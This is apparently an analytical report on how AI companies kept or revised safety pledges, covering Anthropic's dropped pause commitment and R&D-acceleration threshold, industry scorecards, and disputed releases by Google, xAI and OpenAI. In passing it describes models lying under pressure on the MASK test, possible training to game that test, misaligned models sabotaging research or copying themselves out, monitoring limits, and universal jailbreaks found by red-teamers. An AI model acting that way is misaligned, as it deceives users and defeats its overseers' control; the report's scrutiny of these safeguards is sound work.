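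| 3.4 | July 2026 | Research threshold narrowed; redactions disclosed; fewer staff guaranteed the full Risk Report | Mixed |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Its new powers in version 3.2 matter because Anthropic otherwise decides for itself when it needs an outside reviewer.

Version 3.0 described a model that could "significantly help" groups such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make weapons far worse than COVID-19. Version 3.3 requires the model to replace scarce expert knowledge for a well-resourced team, which is harder for a model to do, but it lowers the required severity to effects comparable to COVID-19.

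According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when the appendix doesn't require it. This doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing, because the company could briefly consider a pause and decide against it.

The research threshold has caused the most trouble. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A doubling in the rate of AI progress also meets it, if the doubling plausibly comes from automating research and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, computing and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

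Version 3.4 requires the doubling to hold against two baselines, the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Suppose progress is normally 9-fold a year but would have slowed to 3-fold without AI. That is half the normal rate, because two years of 3-fold progress make 9-fold. If AI tools bring progress back up to 9-fold a year, they have doubled the rate, but the threshold isn't met because progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that in this example AI is only offsetting a slowdown. The reasoning is sound, but it means that AI could account for half of all progress without meeting the threshold.

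The same definition applies if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" a doubling, so if the company expects one, it can't wait for the results. This makes the threshold more demanding, and it became important in November.

### The case for dropping the pause

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the change mainly on the grounds that a pause by one company would let less careful developers take the lead. Anthropic argues in the policy that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If it stopped while others continued, it argues, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

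A pause by Anthropic would make the world less safe only if it raised the risk from rivals by more than it reduced Anthropic's own. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two rivals each have a 3 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that Anthropic, which lacks some safeguard, has a 2 percent chance. The total is about 8 percent. A pause would remove Anthropic's 2 percent, so the rivals' combined risk would have to rise from 6 percent to more than 8, an increase of over a third. This might happen if the rivals had kept certain safeguards only because a careful competitor had them. But it isn't obvious that it would, and Anthropic gives no estimate of the effect in its policy, where it also acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen".

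The strongest objection to the premise is that a pause would also change what other people do. Williams and Freund argue that it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could have prompted governments or competitors to act. A company that gave up billions in sales would be much harder to ignore than one that published a report on high risks and released the model anyway. Critics can add that version 2 already let Anthropic continue if a less careful rival was catching up. If the premise was right, the company could have kept the commitment to pause and used that exception when it applied.

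Williams and Freund reply to the second point that, to use the exception, Anthropic would have had to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. They say it would have been tempted to argue this even when it wasn't true.

That reply resembles the other main premise of the defense, that the old policy pressured Anthropic to deny that its models had dangerous abilities. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, and the test results were seldom clear. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. Those results didn't show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. When the evidence is this unclear,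 even honest staff may lean toward the less expensive conclusion.

The usual remedy for a biased decision-maker is to have someone else decide, but under version 3.0 Anthropic still decides whether its models have crossed a threshold. It must get an outside review only if a model is "highly capable" and the public Risk Report is "significantly redacted". Anthropic's officers, board or trust decide whether either description applies. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework". Anthropic replies that no established organizations do this kind of review.

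The record from 2025 also counts against this premise. Anthropic says that when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, it added the safeguards as a precaution, as it did with ASL-3. The old rule seems to have worked in the one case where it required something substantial. But the ASL-3 requirements were manageable, and the pressure to deny that a model had passed the threshold would have been much greater at a level that required a pause.

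A further reason in Anthropic's announcement is that some of the safeguards for higher levels may be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a study by RAND, a research institute, which found that the strongest standard for protecting models from theft is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. This is a good reason not to promise that safeguard, but a weaker reason not to promise a pause, because the pause was meant for a situation in which Anthropic could build a dangerous model but couldn't protect it.

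### Was the promise firmer than its text?

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but then warmed to it. They still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will use it as an excuse to weaken their own. But they had never thought a pause was likely, and they prefer an honest account of the company's limits, with more disclosure, to a promise it wouldn't keep.

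The critics Williams and Freund describe have a different complaint, which version 3.0 can't resolve because it concerns earlier years. They say that Anthropic made the pause sound more binding than the text made it, and that people trusted the company more than they should have. Williams and Freund partly agree, writing that many people seem to have understood the pause as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

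The text supports the critics on this point. Version 2 stated the commitment without qualification in its main description and mentioned only in a footnote that a competitor's conduct could cancel it. Karnofsky has called the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause the biggest change in version 3. "Implied" is accurate for a promise with such a broad exception, but people usually learn about a company's promises secondhand, and those accounts rarely mention an exception in a footnote. Anthropic stood to benefit if people believed the promise was unqualified, since a company that has promised to stop if necessary can more easily recruit people who worry about AI and reassure legislators.

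None of this proves that Anthropic's leaders meant to mislead anyone. They published the exception, and they may well have believed in 2023 that they would pause. AI was weaker then, and according to the announcement, they hoped that governments would have acted by the time the higher levels arrived. The earlier statements nevertheless gave a false impression, so the revision can be an improvement in honesty, as Williams and Freund think.

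### The separate framework for California

The RSP is voluntary, so no regulator could have made Anthropic keep its commitment to pause. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from the RSP, to meet its legal duties under the act.

The two documents use different definitions of catastrophe. The California act covers an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In the RSP, a catastrophic risk is one on the scale of a threat to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The legal framework must therefore cover many smaller disasters that the RSP leaves out.

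Keeping the RSP separate from the compliance framework is defensible, because if every sentence of the RSP were legally binding, Anthropic's lawyers would probably remove anything ambitious or speculative. But the separation also means that the promise that did most for Anthropic's reputation had no legal force, and the binding framework got little attention. The act's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to the framework, so it may still apply to Anthropic's Risk Reports.

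### How the new promises have fared

Anthropic has kept several of the promises that replaced the pause. It published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026, within the six-month limit. By April it had completed two of its Roadmap goals, one of which was to launch research projects on unusually strong security. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* report that it met another goal in October, when it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. The system had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in the company's reward program combined. Anthropic had expressed only "moderate confidence" that it would manage this by January 2027, so the target wasn't trivial, but the company judged the result itself.

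Anthropic did worse on one of its few unconditional promises, to maintain the ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers, programs that screen conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier, and retroactively raised its estimate of the risk. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, so a gap that long would have lasted until at least April 2026, after version 3.0 took effect. Because the gap went unnoticed, it looks like carelessness rather than a choice. The public learned of it because of the new reports, which is some evidence that disclosure can partly make up for the lost pause.

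### The August report and METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, gave the new reports their most serious test. In a review of the February report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and said it expected the company to revise the public version. In August Anthropic again rated the risk as low, but with less confidence. The company acknowledged in the public report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

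The private version was less reassuring. In it, Anthropic wrote that its central estimate was just under 2 and more likely too high than too low, but that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

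The public wording was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was misleading because a reader would have assumed that Anthropic was comfortably below the policy's threshold of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it hadn't.

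METR could say this much because Anthropic had given it unusual access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with the company's internal data from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. The policy didn't yet require any of this. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that in August the trust had the power to demand an outside review but hadn't used it.

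METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale centered on 1.9, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is nearly 40 percent. Other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. This evidence is too uncertain to show whether the company was above or below 2 in July, so a sentence that appeared to settle the matter claimed too much.

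Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that the evidence could help other developers move faster. A company might give that reason because it feared a race or because it wanted to protect trade secrets. METR could disclose that the redactions existed. An earlier arrangement was more restrictive. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review entirely. Anthropic did not use the veto and redacted nothing, but the policy's rules for a mandatory review don't allow a veto.

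### The November announcement

Anthropic's position changed quickly as it prepared to sell shares. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of its registration statement. On October 26, the company warned that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had happened before, and by then it was also saying that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and "what we expect from future models", not on observations of current ones. It also removed its earlier statement that it had designated no current model as exceeding the threshold.

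The announcement was a forecast, which companies usually avoid making in this kind of document. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much faster it expected progress to become, or when. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, it had said that it didn't think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had written a few days before the announcement that it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes her remark in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

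This sequence partly tests the argument that the old policy discouraged honesty. If the threat of a pause had made Anthropic reluctant to admit that it had reached a threshold, it should have become more willing once the threat was gone. Its admission in November, based on expectations alone, fits that argument. But in August, when a frank answer would not have led to a pause either, it told the public less than it told METR. METR published its criticism only five days before the November announcement, so outside pressure may explain the admission just as well as the new policy does. Anthropic was also selling shares, which gave it other motives. The statement protected it from later complaints that it had concealed a risk, and let it tell investors that its research was about to speed up.

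Meeting the threshold obliges Anthropic, under its own rules, to work toward what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models. It must also carry out its security research, assess its models' alignment systematically and report the results. It doesn't have to pause. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". Version 3.4 of the policy was still in force when Anthropic last updated its policy page on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026).

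Under the policy in force until February, the same finding might have had very different consequences. Version 3.0 took its research threshold from the highest one in the old policy, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic had never fully defined the safeguards required at that level, so it would have had to define and build them, pause, or use its exception. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic has since reworded the threshold and based its finding on expected progress, not on the abilities of a particular model. But Anthropic was much closer to having to act on its old promise than the phrase "these higher levels" in the February announcement suggested.

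### "Not a safe AI company"

Eight days after the announcement, a group of prominent critics released an open statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists signers from opposite sides of the AI debate, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and some people who want AI to advance faster. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. They accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited the decision to drop the pause. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, who signed the statement, criticized the company for racing toward AI that can build itself.

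In September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. A month later, Anthropic filed its registration statement. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company made self-improving AI the core of its business plan and told investors that it would lose to its rivals without it. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

Anthropic answers with the collective-action argument in its policy. A company can consistently want everyone to stop and refuse to stop alone, just as a country can favor disarmament and keep its weapons until others agree. On this view, the company can warn about AI while competing to build it, and it has to remain a leading developer to influence the rules and study the risks.

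But every leading developer can use the same argument. If each continues because the others might be worse, none will stop, and the argument favors Anthropic only if it really is more careful than its rivals. Anthropic used to have a promise that would have shown this by requiring a great sacrifice. The remaining evidence is its disclosures, which include both the unusual access it gave METR and the misleading sentence in August. That evidence doesn't fully support the statement's broad label, because a company can betray people who relied on an old promise and still take more precautions than its competitors. The signers have better support for their claim that Anthropic's warnings shouldn't be taken as a sign that it will hold back.

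### Revised, with doubts about the timing

Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause rather than reinterpreting the existing wording. It published its reasons the same day and kept the old versions available for comparison. As far as the public record shows, Anthropic did not break the original commitment, because it had not yet concluded that any model needed safeguards the company lacked. This last point is the least certain, because Anthropic made that judgment itself.

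Three kinds of evidence would change this verdict. One is internal documents showing that staff had concluded before February 24 that a model had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards, which would mean the revision concealed a broken promise. The relevant documents are those discussing Opus 4.6 in the two weeks between Anthropic admitting that the old research threshold was hard to rule out and removing it. Mowshowitz has endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for what it knows about acceleration, and the subpoena could also cover those weeks.

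Documents from earlier years could also show that Anthropic's leaders had privately decided never to pause but kept describing the policy as a commitment to pause. The promise would then have been insincere from the date of that decision, regardless of what the footnote allowed.

Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. Under version 3.4, the company must obtain a full outside review if a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the research threshold. Anthropic has said that the company has met the threshold but that its newest model has not. If it uses that distinction to avoid a mandatory review, it will have reinterpreted one of the promises it offered in place of the pause.

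## Published pledges and the release of new models

As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic never faced the situation in which it had promised to pause. Promises about testing and reporting apply far more often, because a company keeps or breaks them each time it releases a major model. That should make it possible to count how often companies keep them, and several groups have tried to score the whole industry.

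### Scoring the White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and support uses such as cancer detection. The White House set no penalties for breaking these promises and appointed nobody to check whether the companies kept them.

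Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored all 16 companies on what each had published about itself by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two team members separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (76 percent), and the whole team discussed the rest. The average score was 52 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The average for securing model weights was only 17 percent.

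The indicator for insider threats shows how the scoring worked. The companies had promised "a robust insider threat detection program", comparable to the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. Wang and colleagues gave a company a point if its documents showed that it had such a program for its models or AI services. Anthropic got the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions an insider risk program. OpenAI got a zero, with the explanation "No evidence found". OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators, and a point for this one would have raised its score from 83 to 87 percent.

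Thirteen months after the study's cutoff, OpenAI mentioned its "Insider-Risk programs" in passing in a system card. It may have started them after 2024, or it may already have had them without telling the public. The study doesn't show which, because it measures disclosure, not conduct. Anthropic's point also doesn't show how well its program worked. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its stricter security standard didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders, a decision that would not have lost it the point.

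Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing evidence and score zero on them. The method can also be too generous. Anthropic received four of its 24 points for labeling AI-generated sound and images, although it made no models that produce either. Without those four indicators, it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77 percent instead of 80. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse material there. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research because it published its safety framework, although it disbanded its Superalignment team in the same period.

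The low figure for model weights needs the most careful reading. The paper's detailed results put the average at 23 percent, not 17. The difference comes from Palantir, which has three points in the score table but is listed in the text among the companies with zero. Both averages are low, but companies have good reasons not to describe their defenses to potential thieves, so disclosure is a worse guide to conduct on this commitment than on almost any other.

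### Two scorecards from campaign groups

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made a more specific set of promises, recorded in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Anyone could therefore check whether a company had published its framework in time.

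The Midas Project, a nonprofit that calls itself a watchdog and campaigns for AI companies to honor their commitments, rated each company's policy against the components of the promise. In a press release that February, The Midas Project (2025) said that most of the signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed "to live up to every component". That description covers both companies that missed one component and companies that published nothing. The Midas Project also credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons and deceptive models.

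METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts the policies without grading them. Four companies joined the original sixteen, and METR found twelve companies with a published policy. Counting requires less judgment than grading, but a count can include documents with little in them. The draft xAI published in February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article presenting the Midas Project's findings.

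The third scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to plans for controlling AI much smarter than people. Five of the companies also answered a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades.

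| Company | Grade, Summer 2026 | Average (A+ is 4.3) | White House score, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 80% |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 77% (Google) |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 67% |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Did not sign |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | Did not sign |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Did not sign |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | Did not sign |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Did not sign |

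The institute campaigns to slow the race toward superintelligence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, saying "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff" as he announced the grades. Some of the indicators reflect the institute's own interests. A company scores higher for answering the institute's questionnaire and for having endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The endorsement indicator measures agreement with a campaign. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, founded the advocacy group Encode, whose general counsel publicly attacked OpenAI's conduct in one of the disputes described below. The panel also includes academics with no such connection, such as Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. But the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't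 reconstruct an average of 2.66 the way they can recount OpenAI's 25 points.

OpenAI and its critics can truthfully cite different scores, 83 percent from Wang and colleagues and a C from the institute's panel. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose a minimum standard and gave a point for any constructive step that met it. The panel asked whether a company's precautions were adequate to the danger, and it gave no company more than a D+ for its plans to control very advanced AI. Despite these differences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the companies that appear in both rankings, with Meta behind them.

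The panel also found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It concluded that stated commitments were an unreliable guide to practice. Four releases between March 2025 and February 2026 can show how a company came to depart from a commitment, which an average grade can't. In each case, the company had a written rule and a finished product that seemed not to satisfy it.

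### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared the launch with three sets of promises. Under the White House commitments, Google had agreed to publish reports on major new models that should include "the safety evaluations conducted" and the results of adversarial testing. It had also accepted a G7 code of conduct that asks companies to "publicly report advanced AI systems' capabilities, limitations" and appropriate uses. In Seoul, it had promised "public transparency" about how it conducted safety evaluations, unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit.

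The White House promise covered only models more powerful than those already available. Google would have had difficulty arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was exempt, because it was advertising the model as its most capable and claiming that it "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins".

Google didn't claim an exemption. A spokesperson told Fortune on April 2 that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google still hadn't published the report. It also didn't say whether the British or American government's safety institute had examined the model, although it had promised in Seoul to explain how governments and other outsiders are involved in its risk assessments.

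Nolan and Kahn wrote that Google had reneged on its commitments. On April 9 that was slightly too strong, because none of the passages they quote sets a date. Google did publish a technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated August 1, refers readers to it. The fairest description is that Google was late in keeping a promise that had no deadline. The delay matters because a safety report is most useful to people deciding whether to adopt a new model, and for at least nine days they had only Google's assurance that the tests had gone well.

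If Google had finished its tests before the launch, as the spokesperson said, it only had to write up the results, and it chose to launch first. If some of the tests were unfinished, the spokesperson's account was misleading. Google published nothing at the time that shows which was the case. Its score in the White House study would not have suggested that it would launch a model before publishing its test results, since it had earned six of the seven points for public reporting on its models as of three months earlier.

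Other companies had similar lapses that spring. OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research product weeks after releasing it, and critics called Meta's report on Llama 4 too short and vague.

### The Deep Think update

On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer before answering. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro, the model evaluated in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), had scored 31.1 percent.

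Google had committed in its safety framework to new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the Midas Project asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had also run further evaluations and that these showed the model was "safe to launch".

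The two answers are compatible, but they defend the release in different ways. The first implies that Google had no need to test again, which is hard to reconcile with the framework, because a rise in score from 31 to 85 percent looks like a material increase in performance whatever the underlying model. In Google's defense, a mode that reasons for longer will beat the ordinary version of the same model, so a comparison with the previous version of Deep Think would be fairer. The second answer, if true, satisfies the rule as Gallagher quotes it, because that wording requires Google to evaluate the update but not to publish the results. The case for publication rests on the Seoul promise of transparency and on Google's own precedent, since it gave the previous generation of Deep Think its own model card.

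A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro along with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which describes the model as the company's most advanced for complex tasks. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this model, and that customers therefore used an unannounced model for seven days while Google answered questions by referring to tests of the previous one. Swagath's *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (2026) offers some support by describing the upgraded Deep Think as the technical foundation of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

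If Gallagher is right, the spokesperson's first answer misstated which model customers were using, which is more serious than reading a rule narrowly. The error could still have been careless, since a press officer may not know which model runs behind a product. The public evidence makes Gallagher's inference likely but does not establish it. Two models can share most of their training and differ in the last stages, and Google might honestly have regarded the February version as a late variant of Gemini 3 Pro.

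### Grok Code Fast 1

xAI's rule was a number. In August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline, the company published a full version of its framework. As Gallagher describes it, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test that first establishes what a model believes and then puts it under pressure to say something else. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, with a score of 71.9 percent.

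The company said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. This is partly reasonable, because MASK tests what a model says in conversation, and people don't ask a coding tool for its views. But a coding model works on its own for long stretches and then reports whether the program runs and the tests pass. A user who can't read the code depends on that report. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when it acts on its own like this.

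Gallagher mentions no exemption for coding models in the framework. Companies don't train a model in a week, so xAI almost certainly had Grok Code Fast 1, or something close to it, when it announced the limit, and could have exempted coding models then. Measurement error can't explain the score. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance would move a result of 72 percent by about three points in either direction, and the score was 22 points over the limit.

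Going by the Midas Project's account, this is the clearest of the four breaches. The rule left no room for judgment about what counts as "material" or "meaningful", and xAI gave its reason for setting the rule aside only after the model had failed. xAI may have written the framework with only its chatbot in mind, without consulting the team building the coding model. The breach would then be due to carelessness, but a company can't enforce a safety limit that its product teams don't know about. The Future of Life Institute's panel identified the same weakness more generally, finding that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to the decision to release a model.

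xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate but places it just below the limit, so it is presumably the rate of lying. A result one point under the limit might mean that the rule worked and xAI trained the model to lie less. It might also mean that xAI trained the model to do well on this particular test. Somebody with a fresh set of similar questions could find out.

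### GPT-5.3-Codex

The dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, is about how to read one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework, in force since April 2025, defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each level, the table has columns for the ability, the risk it creates, and the safeguards.

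In the row for High ability in cybersecurity, the last column requires safeguards against misuse by customers before external release. It also requires safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These protect against the model itself acting harmfully while OpenAI's staff use it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company. The column attaches no further condition. According to the middle column, on risks, a model able to get around OpenAI's controls could undermine the company's other precautions "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

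OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. In a post on X, quoted by Fortune (2026), Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high'". In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), however, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level, but couldn't rule it out and was taking a precautionary approach, "activating the associated safeguards".

Much further down in the card, OpenAI disclosed that the safeguards against misalignment were incomplete. It monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, so the monitoring couldn't prevent harm as an adequate safeguard would. In a note, the company said it had "recently realized" that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no sign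 of such autonomy.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. California law now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

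OpenAI has a better argument than its critics allow. The last column is headed "safeguard guidelines", and elsewhere in the framework OpenAI explains that it chooses safeguards by first identifying plausible ways the harm could happen. If the harm requires autonomy and the model has none, the safeguard has no purpose. A separate table, on abilities that OpenAI was still studying, also partly supports OpenAI's argument. For long-range autonomy, it lists a misalignment report as the response whenever a model is High in any category. If that rule had no conditions, OpenAI would have had to produce such a report from July 2025, when it first treated a model as High in biology. Either the drafters intended a narrower rule, or OpenAI had already been failing to meet the requirement for half a year.

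Another passage in the framework is much harder for OpenAI to explain, because it lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that the company can make to show that it has dealt with the risk of a misaligned model. OpenAI could therefore have claimed in a safeguards report on internal use that the model lacked autonomy, and submitted its evidence to the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that judges such reports. Instead, it treated the lack of autonomy as a reason why it didn't need those safeguards at all.

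The evidence would have been thin. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Outside testers reported mixed results. *Model Evaluation*, by the security laboratory Irregular, found that the model "consistently failed to maintain coherent reasoning across multiple stages" of an attack, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI wrote that its own results in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

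OpenAI also treated uncertainty in two opposite ways. It couldn't rule out that the model had reached the High level of cyber ability, so it assumed that it had. It also had no good test for autonomy, but there it assumed that the ability was absent. The first assumption called for safeguards that OpenAI had spent months building, while the second excused it from safeguards that weren't ready. This doesn't prove that OpenAI chose its assumptions for convenience, but a consistent standard of caution would have led to the same assumption in both cases.

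OpenAI had also had time to fix the wording. When it published the framework, it promised "clearer operational guidance" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). In December, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported OpenAI's announcement that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'high'" in cybersecurity. Two months later, OpenAI clarified the rule in the same document that announced the model it applied to. On balance, the text favors the critics, and OpenAI reinterpreted its promise when it could have revised it beforehand. But it deserves credit for writing the note, because outsiders would probably not otherwise have known that the safeguards were missing.

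OpenAI did substantial work to meet the requirement on misuse by customers. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required frequent users of risky functions to prove their identity. Testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the monitoring system and found six complete "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably get prohibited answers. The UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that the jailbreaks should not block the release because its other protections would still catch offenders. It is impossible to tell from the framework's text whether this was enough, because the text requires OpenAI only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk and lets the company decide what is sufficient.

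### A costly rule that OpenAI mostly followed

The best-documented case of a company acting on such a rule against its commercial interest also involves OpenAI. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model with Critical cybersecurity ability until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was "pausing internal activities involving Astra" that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

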